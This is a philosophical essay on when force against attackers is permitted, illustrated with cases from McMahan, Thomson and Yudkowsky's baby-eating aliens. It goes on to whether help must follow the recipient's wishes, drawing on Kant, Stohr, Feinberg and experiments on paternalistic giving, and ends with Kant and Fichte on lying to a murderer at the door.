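McMahan shows how easy it is to lose sight of this. A villain pulls the trigger of a gun that you have secretly unloaded. A second villain is about to shoot you from a basement window, and you can survive only by shooting the first so that his body falls in front of the window. The first villain is harmless, but McMahan finds it hard to believe that you would wrong him by shooting him. Now suppose the first villain checks his gun, finds it empty and doesn't pull the trigger. It seems odd that this discovery should make it wrong to shoot him. But if you may still shoot him, the same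 might seem true of someone who merely intends to kill you later, who tried to last month, or who murdered someone else and was never punished. At the end of the series is a harmless man who is just "thoroughly nasty". McMahan says we must draw a line before we reach him, but does not know where to draw it if blame alone can make people liable.

He therefore suggests that only people who are causally responsible for a threat are liable. He argues from the case of two careful drivers who have taken the same small risk of hurting others. One car goes out of control and heads for the other. Most people think the driver in danger may defend himself and the other may not fight back, though the two differ only in luck. If luck can make that difference, the villain with the empty gun may also escape liability by luck.

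This argument is not conclusive. One can accept that luck decides between two innocent drivers but deny that it should protect someone who has pulled a trigger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a firing squad in which only one of five riflemen has real bullets, and none of them knows which. If the prisoner could escape by shooting any one of them, it is hard to believe that he would have to pick the one with real bullets. But each rifleman would be liable because he has aimed a gun at a man and is about to fire, so extending liability to failed attempts would not make anyone liable for his values.

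A harder case is a man who has made firm plans to kill you next month. Thomson's premise that he will kill you unless you kill him could already be true. In practice it hardly ever is, because you could move, warn the police or have him arrested, and he could change his mind. If none of this were possible, many people would think you may kill him before he attacks. They would be relying on a prediction that he will kill you, and the same prediction about someone who didn't hate you, such as a hired killer who liked you, would support the same conclusion.

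### Innocent attackers and disarmed ones

The accounts disagree most about people who attack without evil aims. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, discusses "minimally responsible" threateners, who include people acting under duress and people whose cognitive impairments make it very hard to recognise what they should do. It seems harsh to say that such people have lost their right to life, but it also seems harsh to tell their victims not to defend themselves.

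Blame may matter more to how much danger a defender must accept. Ford argues that if both people can survive by sharing the harm or risk, the defender must share it equally with a blameless attacker, but owes less to a culpable one. Thomson thinks an attacker's fault makes no difference when your life is at stake, but might when you would otherwise lose only your left foot. So once there is an attack, the attacker's evil aim can reduce what the victim must do to spare them.

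Once the hating driver's truck has broken down and you have taken his keys, he is no longer about to violate your right, so Thomson's argument does not apply to him. McMahan reaches the same result because he thinks people can be liable only to harm that is needed to prevent a threat. Externalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, think liability depends on what the attacker has done and not on the defender's options. They agree that killing the driver now would be wrong, but some of them have to say that it would not wrong *him*. Steinhoff's principle of reciprocity might have a similar implication, though killing a man who is tied to a chair is not an act of defence, necessary or unnecessary.

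The disarmed man could more plausibly complain. On one proposal, everyone has a humanitarian right not to be seriously harmed when others can easily avoid harming them, and no one can forfeit this right by committing a crime. This right would give him a claim of his own without requiring his victim to take any great risk for him.

### Five attackers and five bystanders

In a footnote, Carlsmith mentions two cases in which you can save your own life only by killing five people. If the five have broken into your house to kill you, you may kill them all. But if they are on the road and you can reach the hospital alive only by running them over, you must not do it.

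The attackers are liable, so what matters is whether killing each of them is proportionate to what he is doing. If it is proportionate for one, it is proportionate for the next. The people on the road are not liable, and only a much greater good than one life could justify killing them. For the same reason, McMahan thinks a victim should break an attacker's arm rather than defend himself in a way that does a smaller injury to a bystander. (Many philosophers are uneasy about counting attackers one at a time, since it seems to put no limit on how many a person may kill. The worry is greatest if they are not fully to blame.)

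The five people's values make no difference to either verdict. You may defend yourself even if the attackers share your religion and politics, love their children, and want only your money. If the five on the road belong to a sect that prays every morning for your death, but they are out for a walk and have no idea you are in the car, you still may not run them over.

Now suppose the members of the sect learn that you are dying and link arms across the road to keep you from the hospital. They are standing exactly where the walkers stood, but it is much more plausible that you may drive on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a person who blocks someone's escape from a fire. He seems liable if he does it maliciously, but not if he does it innocently. This is a difficulty for Thomson, who also wants to protect innocent obstructors but thinks fault is irrelevant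 when a life is at stake. So whether others may use force against someone can depend on what he is trying to do as well as on his outward conduct, but he has to be doing something.

Korsgaard's rule that we may resist people for their methods but not for their purposes needs the same correction. Standing in a road is not objectionable in itself, but it becomes an objectionable method when people do it in order to let someone die.

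### The species that eats its children

Thomson holds that a third party may do anything to save your life that you may do yourself, with some exceptions for victims who would rather defend themselves. This principle is harder to apply when the victims belong to another society whose members think the killing is right.

Yudkowsky wrote *Three Worlds Collide* partly to illustrate some points about metaethics. In its first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens* (2009), a human starship meets a crystalline species that produces far more young than it can feed. A parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat nearly all of them. The children can think and talk, and they scream as the adults eat them. The adults love their children and have the technology to limit births, but they choose not to use it because they regard the killing as a holy sacrifice. Their word for "good" literally means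 "to eat children".

One of the crew asks whether humans could convince the aliens that they are wrong. Nobody thinks so, because the aliens aren't missing any facts. The story thus rules out persuasion, which necessity would normally require people to try first. It also makes the scale of the killing enormous. The ship's pilot says the aliens kill ten times as many children every year as there are adults.

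The children are not liable to any harm, and they try to run away. On Thomson's account, others may use force to save them because their parents are about to violate their rights. McMahan's account should give the same answer, because the parents knowingly choose to kill. Someone who thinks only blameworthy attackers are liable would have to decide whether sincere devotion to a terrible ideal is an excuse. If it is, the most conscientious parents would, oddly, have the strongest claim to be left alone.

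When the pilot proposes an invasion to rescue the children, a colleague asks what will happen when they grow up and want to eat children of their own. Humans could exterminate the species or guard it forever. They could also alter its genes so that the aliens gave birth to only one child at a time, but the ship's psychologist expects that the aliens would then grow up loathing themselves.

A rescued child is in the same position as the man who wants to murder but has done nothing. The child will one day have an evil aim, and perhaps everyone can predict it, but he does not lose his claim to life when he acquires it. The rescuers could stop him from eating his own children, and would have to keep stopping him. Permission to defend someone against an attack does not include permission to remake the attacker's mind, though remaking it might be less cruel here than guarding him all his life.

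The story then introduces a third species, much more powerful than humans, which is appalled that humans let their children feel pain and proposes to change humans so that they cannot feel it. It could say that it is only protecting victims who never consented. Humans can answer that a parent who lets a child learn to climb trees is not attacking the child, and that altering a whole species is out of proportion to grazed knees. These are good answers, but they rely on a judgement about which harms are serious enough to justify intervening, which the powerful species does not share.

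### Societies that are only wasteful

Carlsmith imagines a peaceful civilisation of paperclip-makers in which nobody needs rescuing. He notices that when Yudkowsky wants an interviewer to feel tempted to take over an alien world, Yudkowsky appeals to war or something like factory farming there, rather than to aliens who use their resources on boring things. This suggests that most people are willing to use force only when there are victims.

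Someone who wants to fill the paperclip-makers' planet with joy might still have a lesser-evil justification. He could admit that the paperclip-makers have done nothing to lose their rights, but say that so much joy outweighs the rights of a few million aliens. Carlsmith observes that any view on which large enough stakes can override a right faces this problem, because the value one could create from a planet or a galaxy soon passes any threshold. The best reply is that the goods at stake are different. In the trolley case, five people will die if nobody acts, whereas the joyful beings do not exist yet and will have no complaint if nobody creates them. This reply will not satisfy a utilitarian who thinks creating happiness is just as important as preventing death.

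### Humanitarian intervention

Carlsmith accepts that some abuses within a country justify crossing its borders. The political theorist Michael Walzer defended a similar exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that foreign armies should generally stay out of a country's internal conflicts but may intervene to stop massacres and enslavement. At a 2005 summit, United Nations members accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and said they were prepared to take collective action through the Security Council. The list covers things governments do to people, and doesn't include having a state religion or a wasteful economy.

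Real wars fit the self-defence model badly, because the people who die are seldom those with evil aims. When a dictator orders a massacre and another country invades in response, the invading army kills conscripts who may know nothing about the massacre and reasonably believe they are defending their homes. These conscripts resemble McMahan's frightened resident, so anyone who thinks only blameworthy attackers are liable would find most such wars very hard to justify.

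Justified interventions can also kill bystanders. McMahan imagines a pilot in a just war who has to bomb a military site near a border, knowing that the explosion will kill some civilians in the neutral country next door. The site is important enough to justify this. The civilians cannot get away, but they have an anti-aircraft gun. McMahan thinks that the pilot may drop the bomb, that the civilians may shoot him down, and that he may fire on them first to prevent it, while everyone else must stay neutral. The result is uncomfortable, but it reflects the fact that a justified intervention can wrong people, who do not have to put up with it just because it is justified.

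What the victims want also matters. Thomson thinks an outsider can be guilty of "barging in", though not usually when a life is at stake. People facing a massacre probably want help from almost anyone, but people whose government is oppressive but not murderous may prefer it to a foreign invasion. The invaders' belief that they have better values does not entitle them to make that choice for the people who live there.

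### Execution

A convicted murderer in prison is like a disarmed attacker. Unless he is likely to kill guards or other prisoners and nothing else will stop him, self-defence gives no reason to kill him. Someone who supports executing him has to argue that he deserves it or that it will deter others.

McMahan separates desert from liability. If a man deserves to die, that is a reason to kill him even when nobody's safety depends on it, but an attacker's liability to be killed is not. Quong also holds that desert plays no part in justifying defensive harm. One can therefore accept that people may kill attackers and still deny that anyone loses their claim to life because of past evil.

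Kant wrote that if the people of an island decided to leave and scatter over the world, they should first execute the last murderer in their prison. He thought this treated the murderer as a responsible person. Hill's imagined choosers would have strong reasons to reject Kant's rule, because courts make mistakes and cannot undo an execution. Even Augustine, who defended fining and exiling heretics, asked a Roman official to spare Donatists who had confessed to murdering a priest.

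Farrell's *Justification of Deterrent Violence* tries to extend the reasoning behind self-defence to punishment. If leaving a crime unpunished would expose innocent people to further attacks, the criminal has created that danger, and they may impose a proportionate harm on him to reduce it. This is a reasonable defence of punishment, but it supports execution only if execution protects people better than prison does. In 2012 the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty raised murder rates, lowered them or had no effect. Until someone can show that it saves lives, the case for it rests on the claim that some criminals deserve to die.

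### Where the five positions part

All five positions are compatible with the view that you may kill an attacker when nothing milder will save you. They differ on how the number of people involved matters and how early you may act.

Concern for welfare fits Carlsmith's two cases worst. Someone who simply adds up lives counts five dead attackers as five deaths, so he has to explain why you may kill them to save yourself. He can say that they would probably kill again, or that a rule allowing self-defence discourages attacks. If neither were true, he would have to conclude that you should let them kill you. Adding up lives can also lead him to favour killing a man who has done nothing. If the man has a 60% chance of murdering two people and can't be stopped any other way, killing him saves 1.2 lives on average and takes one. Utilitarians usually reply that a rule allowing such killings would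 do far more harm than good, which is very likely true under any government that has ever existed.

The bargaining view can also permit killing people before they attack. Hobbes thought this was reasonable where no ruler keeps the peace. Scanlon's theory gives a man who has done nothing a better argument against being killed, because he could reasonably reject a principle that let others kill him however well he behaved. An attacker has a weaker objection, since he can usually save himself by stopping. Respect for persons and toleration also support this distinction between attackers and people who have done nothing. Someone who believes that the right values should prevail may not care about the distinction, but he needs a further premise to conclude that others may kill a man because his values are evil.

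Part of this disagreement is factual. If people could predict murders reliably, and could stop them only by killing, many who now reject early killing might accept it. To test whether the aim itself matters, we need a case where the person who has it poses no danger. One such case is a man who hates you and would gladly kill you, but is permanently paralysed and has never harmed anyone. McMahan's second villain is at the basement window, and you could save yourself by pushing the man's wheelchair in front of it. If an evil aim weakened his claim to life, it should be easier to justify using him as a shield than using a kind man in the same chair. Most people would probably say you may not use either man. Anyone who thinks you may use the hater as a shield has to explain how much hatred is enough, and why you may not also use the many harmless people who have at some time wished somebody dead.

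## Whether help must be given on the recipient's terms

Someone who never kills or coerces anyone has met her negative duties, even if she never helps anyone. Positive duties are harder to pin down, because people with different values disagree about what counts as help. Suppose the collector has an infected leg but asks his neighbour for a large box of paperclips. She has $40 to spare, which would buy either the paperclips or a course of antibiotics. Carlsmith thinks nice agents help others on the recipients' terms. If Carlsmith is right, she should apparently buy the paperclips.

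### Kant on other people's happiness

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, a translation from his *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant names two ends that everyone has a duty to adopt: one's own perfection and the happiness of others. People already want their own happiness, so they need no duty to pursue it. Nor can I make another adult perfect, because a person's perfection lies in setting his own ends by his own idea of duty, which only he can do. So the neighbour should care whether the collector is happy, but she has no duty to improve his character.

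Kant argues for the duty to help from the fact that everybody wants help when he needs it. A person who wants this is asking others to treat his happiness as one of their ends, and he can want it as a rule for everyone only if he will do the same for them. The argument also suggests that the recipient's idea of happiness should count, because when I am in trouble I want help with my own aims rather than the ones my rescuer would have picked for me.

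Baron and Fahmy's *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* collects the passages in which Kant rejects paternalism, the overriding or bypassing of someone's choice for their own good. Kant denies that I can benefit someone by "forcing a gift upon him" that suits only my concept of happiness. He makes exceptions for young children and the insane, and he limits the duty of beneficence to permissible ends.

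According to Kant, other people decide what belongs to their own happiness, but I may decline to give them many things that they think will make them happy and I do not, unless they have a right to those things. If the collector wants paperclips, his neighbour cannot claim to be benefiting him by filling his shed with stamps, but he cannot insist that she give him paperclips either. She helps him by giving him something he wants that she is also willing to give.

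Kant does, however, speak of the "bitter merit" of promoting people's true welfare when they do not recognise it as such. Taken alone, this remark might permit giving the collector medicine against his wishes. But Kant is thinking of ungrateful people, so he may mean only that they will not admit that anyone has helped them.

Kant often writes of helping people "in need", which seems to cover the medicine but not the paperclips. Baron and Fahmy reject this narrow reading because he also describes the duty as making others' ends one's own, without limiting it to need. Herman, in *Challenges of Beneficence*, likewise proposes that helping should mean engaging with a person's ends and not just meeting needs, and she divides the duty to assist into three. If they are right, buying the paperclips would count as helping, but it would not follow that anyone is obliged to do it.

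### How much the duty leaves open

Beneficence is a wide duty, which, as Korsgaard explains, gives us an end but does not specify what we must do towards it, or how much. The neighbour could fulfil it by driving the collector to a flea market or by teaching a child to read. She may also do far more for her friends than for strangers. Since the duty gives no one a right to compel her, the collector cannot demand the lift.

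It is less clear how good a reason she needs for refusing him. Kant says a wide duty permits us to limit one duty by another, such as love of our neighbours in general by love of our parents, but not to make exceptions. On a strict reading, which scholars call rigorist, she may refuse the lift in order to nurse her father, but not because she would rather stay at home and do nothing. Baron and Fahmy think this is less severe than it sounds. Reading a novel may develop her mind, and Kant thinks people have a duty of friendship, so an evening with friends is also a good enough reason. One might reply that if excuses are so easy to find, the strict reading forbids very little.

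Other scholars take Kant to mean only that a person may not give up the end of other people's happiness altogether. Baron and Fahmy find this reading strained, since the passage concerns how to pursue an end one has already adopted. They admit that the text is obscure, but insist that someone who helps only when it is very easy has not really made other people's happiness her end.

### A person's real good

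Kant's rule works well when the recipient's ends are sensible. Stohr (2009), in *Minding Others' Business*, gives the example of a helper who offers to paint your house, decides that the colour you chose is ugly, and uses a different one. It would have been better not to offer. Stohr thinks the rule works much less well when people choose ends that are bad for them. She distinguishes "happiness", which is getting what one has chosen, from "flourishing", which is one's overall good judged more objectively, and she argues that loving someone requires caring about both.

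A friend can correct your mistake about means without disrespect. If you have set your heart on living in Africa and are about to take a job in Suriname, she helps you on your own terms by showing you on a map that Suriname is in South America. Stohr contrasts this with the case of Jane Fairfax in Jane Austen's *Emma*, who expects to become a governess and thinks the life so grim that it hardly matters which post she takes. Mrs Elton hunts for a post on her behalf, though Jane has asked her not to. This is disrespectful, but Stohr points out that Mrs Elton is right to think that posts differ, since another former governess in the novel has a very happy life. Jane's mistake is about what is worth having, so information about means will not correct it.

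Stohr imagines a friend with a drinking problem who has just had surgery, is on medication that makes alcohol dangerous, and has ignored every argument against drinking. Stohr thinks it can be right to pour the friend's drink down the sink, at least if it is done openly, and that this ought to count as beneficence, although on Kant's account it cannot. A Kantian might answer that pouring it out serves the ends the friend would have if she were fully rational, much as Harsanyi counts people's true preferences rather than their manifest ones. Stohr accepts this answer for someone who is drunk for an evening, because we know what he is normally like. But when the addiction is lasting, she thinks the fully rational self is something of a fiction, and that the more we serve it, the less we respect the actual person.

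The example may prove less than Stohr wants. The friend presumably had the operation because she wanted to get well, in which case pouring away her drink thwarts one of her ends for the sake of another. The dispute is over who may rank those ends. If she had never wanted to recover, it would be much less obvious that anyone else had the right to pour her drink away.

A rule that people should serve one another's real good seems to permit the zealot to interfere just as it permits the drinker's friend. Stohr relies on the virtue of humility to restrain people from meddling, and says that it should restrain some more than others. That is true, but zealots are unlikely to think they need more restraint.

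### Sharing ends

Kyla Ebels-Duggan's *Against Beneficence* (2008) criticises the idea that love between adults consists in promoting each other's welfare. A benefactor works out what would be good for somebody and tries to bring it about. This suits a parent with a small child, but if two adults treated each other this way, each would be managing the other's life. Ebels-Duggan proposes that we should instead share the ends of those we love, and treat the fact that they chose something as a reason to think it worth choosing.

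Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, count Ebels-Duggan among several philosophers who separate love from seeking the other's good. Another is J. David Velleman, who thinks love is an attitude towards the person and "not toward any result at all". On Ebels-Duggan's view, lovers do have results to pursue, namely the ones their partners are pursuing.

A friend who took her view would help the collector sort his boxes because sorting them matters to him, and would suspect that it was worth doing. He would probably prefer this to being an object of concern. However, the neighbour does not love him, and she could not share the ends of everyone in her street. It is also unclear what the friend should do when he asks for paperclips instead of medicine. Because friends share each other's ends, she could tell him that his recovery is now one of hers and ask him to share it. This would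 let her argue with him but not overrule him.

### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty*, Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks an officer may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited to think.

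The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). *Soft* paternalism permits interference with a dangerous choice only if the choice is not voluntary enough to be the person's own, or if a brief interference is needed to find out whether it is. Ignorance or delirium can make a choice insufficiently voluntary. *Hard* paternalism permits interference even when a competent adult understands the danger and accepts it. If the man on the bridge says he knows the planks are rotten and wants to cross anyway, a soft paternalist must let him, but a hard paternalist may still stop him. Feinberg defended soft paternalism, though he doubted that it was really paternalism.

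His distinction helps only if people judge how someone made a choice separately from what he chose. Otherwise the neighbour could treat the request for paperclips as proof that the collector was not in his right mind, and a soft paternalist could do everything that a hard one would.

### Paperclips or medicine

The right response to the collector depends on why he turns down the medicine. If he thinks the infection is a bruise, his neighbour should tell him otherwise. If he is delirious with fever, soft paternalism allows a doctor to treat him until he can decide for himself.

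Suppose instead that he understands he may die, but hopes to add a box every month for the next twenty years. The medicine could bring him 240 boxes, and refusing it might bring him one. He would then be making the same sort of mistake as the person bound for Suriname, and his neighbour can point it out without claiming that health matters more than paperclips. Kant's duty to support people's capacity to choose ends gives another reason to favour the medicine, because the collector will lose that capacity if he dies. This reason does not depend on ranking his aims.

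The values really conflict only if the collector would rather complete his collection with one last box than go on living without it. Even then, respect does not require his neighbour to buy the box. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. It does not follow that his claim to help with the monument is as strong as his claim to help with getting enough to eat would be. The collector likewise cannot decide how strong a claim he has on other people by deciding what matters most to him.

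She may offer him the medicine, as long as he can refuse it. Hiding it in his soup would wrong him for the same reason that putting meat in the stew wronged the zealot. Holding him down to inject it would be hard paternalism and need a much better justification than her belief that his collection is silly.

If the neighbour offers the collector only the medicine, he keeps every option he had before and gains one, so her offer does not override his choice. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has argued that a refusal can still be paternalistic. If I decline to help you build shelves because I am tired, I am not being paternalistic, but I am if I decline because I think you ought to become more self-reliant. The collector could make a similar complaint if his neighbour would have given anyone else the cash. The complaint has some force, but hardly enough to oblige her to pay for a choice that she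 expects to kill him.

If she owed him the $40 for mending her fence, however, she would have to pay him, because Kant's permission to decline does not cover things the other person has a right to. She could only plead with him about how to spend it. She also should not offer the medicine on condition that he throw his collection away, because she would be using his illness to make him give up an aim that is his to keep or abandon.

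### How people choose to help

Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Helping* describes a homeless person and a friend who each ask you for a few dollars to buy lunch. You could give either one cash or part of your sandwich, and you may well choose differently for each. Several experiments have examined such choices.

Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007), in *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, let people donate to a smoker with diabetes. The patient was willing to pay for nicotine patches, but less than the market price, so would presumably have spent a cash gift on something else. Average donations were 40% larger among people who could give patches than among those who could give money. When donors could give both, more than 90% of what they gave was patches. The results were similar when the experimenters changed the framing, replaced the money with food stamps, or replaced the patches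 with exercise.

This does not necessarily leave the patient worse off by their own standards. For every $100 that donors would give in cash, they would give $140 worth of patches. The patches are the better gift if the patient values them at more than about 71% of their price. So a rule that help must always come as cash could leave some recipients worse off if it led donors to give less.

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied 303 people in Cologne who decided which payments would be available to somebody else. Another 124 people took part as recipients. The deciders could remove options from a menu of three, as long as they left at least one. They gained nothing by removing any, and they could send advice instead. On one of the menus, they did this:

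| Paid today | Paid in six months | Deciders who withheld the option |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €15 | 5.3% |
| €2 | €9 | 14.5% |
| €4 | €2 | 31.4% |

Across the main set of menus, 38.3% of the deciders never removed anything. Those who did usually believed they were helping: in 65% of the cases where they removed an option, they said that the smaller menu was better for the recipient. "I wanted to protect him from himself," one explained. (Ambuehl and colleagues call removing options "hard" paternalism and advising against them "soft", which is not Feinberg's distinction.)

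The deciders removed options just as often when the experimenters delayed every payment by a further week, which suggests they were not simply guarding recipients against the lure of immediate cash. They took some account of recipients' feelings, imposing more patience on people who called themselves impatient and regretted it than on people who were impatient and content. They also relied heavily on themselves as a model. More patient deciders imposed more patience, and deciders wrongly assumed that other people's choices would resemble their own.

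*Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself* (Schroeder, Waytz and Epley, 2017) reports nine experiments on why people prefer restrictive help for others. In the first, 100 Americans rated themselves more capable of planning and self-control than poor people in Kenya and Uganda, and expected to spend a gift of cash more wisely. The less capable they thought the recipients were, the less they gave to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash.

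The second experiment tested whether impressions of this kind cause the difference. In it, 202 people read about the "Nians", an invented name for Kenyans. Half read, for instance, that 14% of Nians were illiterate, and the other half that 86% were literate. Each person then divided 25 cents between themselves, GiveDirectly and the Red Cross, which represented charities that provide goods. Those who had read the flattering version gave GiveDirectly about 2 cents more than the Red Cross on average, and the others gave it about 1 cent less. The sums are tiny, but both groups had received the same facts. Making the Nians seem poorer raised total giving from 7 cents to 10, without significantly changing which charity people favoured.

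In a third experiment, 518 visitors to a Chicago museum voted on where to send $1,000. They also chose more restrictive help when they heard the recipients described as less capable. People can come to see themselves as less capable too. Americans surveyed the day after Thanksgiving dinner thought restrictive policies against obesity would work better on themselves than did those surveyed the day before.

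In the last experiment, receiving restrictive help made people seem less mentally capable to observers. This supports Kant's concern that a gift can humiliate. Baron and Fahmy report that Kant advised a rich giver to act as though the recipient were doing him an honour by accepting, or better still to give in secret.

These findings don't settle what people owe one another, since most donors could be wrong to prefer patches. But anyone who wants to serve another person's real good has to find out what it is, and the experiments suggest that strangers are bad at this. They project their own ideals, and the wording of a statistic can change their opinion of somebody's mind. This is a good reason to distrust hard paternalism between strangers. It is a weaker reason to distrust paternalism from the friend in Stohr's example, who knows the drinker well, or from a doctor who knows what an untreated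 infection does. The experiments also don't show that recipients would have chosen wisely if left alone.

### What help costs

Peter Singer argued in 1972 that affluent people have the same duty to help the distant poor as a passer-by has to save a child drowning in a pond. *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* quotes his principle that one ought to prevent something significantly bad if one can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. On this principle, help can be a duty even when it requires a large sacrifice, if the other person would lose much more without it.

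Kant asks less of the helper. Each person must sacrifice part of their welfare for others, but nobody can say exactly how much, and it depends largely on what that person truly needs. Kant thinks a rule requiring everyone to give up their own true needs for other people's happiness would contradict itself. He leaves each person to judge what those needs are, so people can exaggerate them to avoid helping.

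Cheap help can be a duty where costly help is not because the reasons on both sides have weight. The collector's wish is reason enough to hand over an old jar of paperclips, but not to give up a month's wages. Scanlon reaches a similar result by comparing complaints. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, he imagines learning in conversation that you have information that would save someone a great deal of work on her life's project. It would be wrong to keep it from her out of mere indifference, although she is not in need and you may not care for the project. (Cheapness does not help if the aim is evil. Telling the murderer which way his rival went would take only a few seconds.)

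How much the help demands of the helper also affects whose terms should prevail. Suppose the neighbour is going to the shops anyway, and the collector gives her $40 to buy paperclips. The errand would take her little effort and none of her own money, so if she refuses, it can only be because of what she thinks of his choice. She may refuse if she believes the errand would help to kill him. But if she agrees and then buys antibiotics instead, she has failed to do what he asked, like the helper who painted the house the wrong colour.

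Small favours add up, too. Ten minutes a day for the collector comes to about sixty hours a year. Liam Murphy has argued that nobody has to do more than her fair share just because others are not doing theirs. *Give Till It Hurts?* tests this with a woman called Mel, who can throw life preservers to drowning people while other bystanders refuse to. It is hard to believe that she may stop after one, since each further throw takes little effort and a life depends on it. When only paperclips depend on the next favour, the latitude in Kant's duty allows the neighbour to stop for now.

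Nearly all help costs the rich little, and Kant thought they should hardly regard giving it as meritorious, because it requires no sacrifice. According to Baron and Fahmy, he also doubted whether it should be called beneficence, since most of the rich had become so only because unjust governments favoured them. If he was right, some of what they give away already belongs to the people who receive it. A rich neighbour would then have no more right to insist on medicine than if she owed the collector money for mending her fence.

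## Serving aims one thinks evil

Someone who finds paperclips pointless may still drive a paperclip collector to a flea market, but few people think she should drive a man who plans to murder his rival to the rival's house. Kant's duty to help covers only permissible ends, and Harsanyi gives malicious wishes no weight. Refusing to help is harder when the would-be murderer demands an answer on the spot, when he needs a doctor, or when peace depends on a deal with someone like him.

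### The murderer at the door

In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant attacked "a German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether our friend was hiding in our house. Constant thought that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Kant replied in *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy* that the lie would be wrong even if we could not avoid answering yes or no.

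Kant adds that the liar must answer for whatever follows. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend is out, and your friend has in fact slipped out without your noticing. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant says a court could hold you responsible for the death. If you had truthfully said you thought he was at home, neighbours might have seized the murderer while he searched the house, and no court could have blamed you, whatever happened.

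Most readers find this appalling. Korsgaard tries, in three steps, to avoid Kant's conclusion while keeping most of his ethics. She begins with his formula of universal law, which forbids acting on a principle, or "maxim", that one could not will everyone to follow. On her reading, a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everybody did it. Making false promises to get cash fails, because people would stop believing such promises. Lying to the murderer passes, because he hides his purpose and assumes you do not know he is a murderer, so he would not expect you to lie to him even if everyone lied to murderers.

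Her second step applies the formula of humanity, which gives the opposite answer, since every lie fails its test of possible assent.

In her third step, Korsgaard explains the conflict with an idea from Rawls, who distinguished principles for a society where everyone acts justly from principles for worse conditions. She treats the formula of humanity as an ideal for ordinary life. When living up to it would make people tools of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and they may depart from it. The formula of universal law still binds them, so they may never do what others in their position could not also do. Korsgaard compares these principles for dealing with evil to Kant's laws of war. Kant thought nations should aim at peace, but he did not ask them to let their enemies overrun them, and he drew up rules for fighting with eventual peace in view.

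This shows only that you *may* lie. Korsgaard argues that you also should, out of mutual aid and a refusal to be a tool of evil. In Kant's system a duty to help can never justify breaking a strict duty, so the victim's danger counts in favour of the lie only if the lie is already permissible. It is permissible because of the murderer's deceit, not his purpose. Korsgaard also accepts Kant's view that someone who tells the murderer the truth takes no part in the crime, though she thinks it is morally bad not to lie.

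Korsgaard's theory improves on the usual advice to break moral rules when keeping them would have "very bad" results. Under that advice, people have to guess how bad the results must be, and may be tempted to make exceptions for results that are only slightly bad. People can often tell when someone is using force or deceit, but to know whether she is becoming a tool of evil, the person answering the door also has to judge what the caller wants.

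Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, disputes the first step. He argues that the liar's maxim is "lie to murderers", not "lie to people you believe are murderers". The murderer knows he is one, so if everyone lied to murderers as a matter of natural law, he could work out that you would lie to him, and the lie would fail. Pruss thinks maxims take this objective form because they express what people value. A philanthropist who wants to support good scientists does not merely want to support people she *thinks* are good scientists, so a friend who helped her fund a quack would not be helping her.

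Pruss is right about the philanthropist, but his version of the test requires us to imagine people lying to murderers they have not recognised. Korsgaard could also reply that the lie is meant to keep the friend hidden. In a footnote, she imagines people announcing that they will say whatever is needed to conceal the truth. If every murderer knew this, and people did not mechanically say the opposite of what they believed, he would learn nothing by asking, so the friend would still be hidden even though the lies no longer deceived anyone.

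### What a court may punish

Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door... One More Time*, argues that Kant's essay is about what a court may punish, not personal ethics, as readers have assumed. On this reading, Kant thinks the lie does not wrong the murderer, who has no right to your information and wrongs you by forcing you to answer. Words alone usually take nothing from anybody, since the listener is free to disbelieve them, though defamation and lies told while making a contract are exceptions. Kant still thinks the liar does wrong "in general", because people could not make agreements, or even ask for directions, if everyone felt entitled to lie.

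The liability resembles liability in more ordinary cases. If you lie to a stranger who asks for directions, and he ends up in a dangerous district where someone robs him, you are partly responsible even though you never intended it. Someone who lies to a murderer also helps determine what happens next. She takes no part in it if she tells the truth, and Varden thinks the law must leave her free to tell the truth. Otherwise anyone who ran into her house could legally oblige her to help deceive a killer. She is not liable if she and the friend hiding in her house agreed on the lie and he then ran outside anyway, because he took that risk himself.

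Critics often replace the murderer with a Nazi officer looking for Jews. Kant thought that lying to a public authority wrongs everyone it represents, but Varden argues that the Nazi regime was not a public authority, so nobody had a duty to tell its officers the truth. The regime denied many of its subjects even the right to their own bodies, and it was closer to what Kant called barbarism, meaning power without freedom or law.

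On Varden's reading, Kant does not care more about the murderer than about his victim. But the person at the door wants to know what she should do, and learning what a court could do to her afterwards does not help her much. The comparison with the stranger is also unfair to her, since she lied to save a life and the person who gave false directions had no such excuse.

### Fichte's answer

On the legal reading, Kant wants people to be truthful to protect the conditions in which they can live together under law. Nisenbaum (2025), in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, further objects that Kant does not address the fact that the murderer is already destroying those conditions.

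Nisenbaum gives a qualified defence of the answer that Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a German philosopher influenced by Kant, published in 1798. Fichte also forbade the lie, but he asked why you should tell the man either the truth or a lie. You could tell him that you owe him no answer, that he seems to intend something evil and should give it up, and that if he doesn't, you will defend his victim at the risk of your own life. Fichte suspected that philosophers who thought of no response but lying were afraid for themselves.

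This view rests on Fichte's theory that people do evil because they fail to reflect. A man startled by your courage might calm down and think. In Nisenbaum's example, he is chasing someone who never repaid a large debt, and on reflection he settles for a repayment plan. She compares the theory with Hannah Arendt's report on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, one of the main organisers of the Holocaust, whom Arendt found strikingly unable to think.

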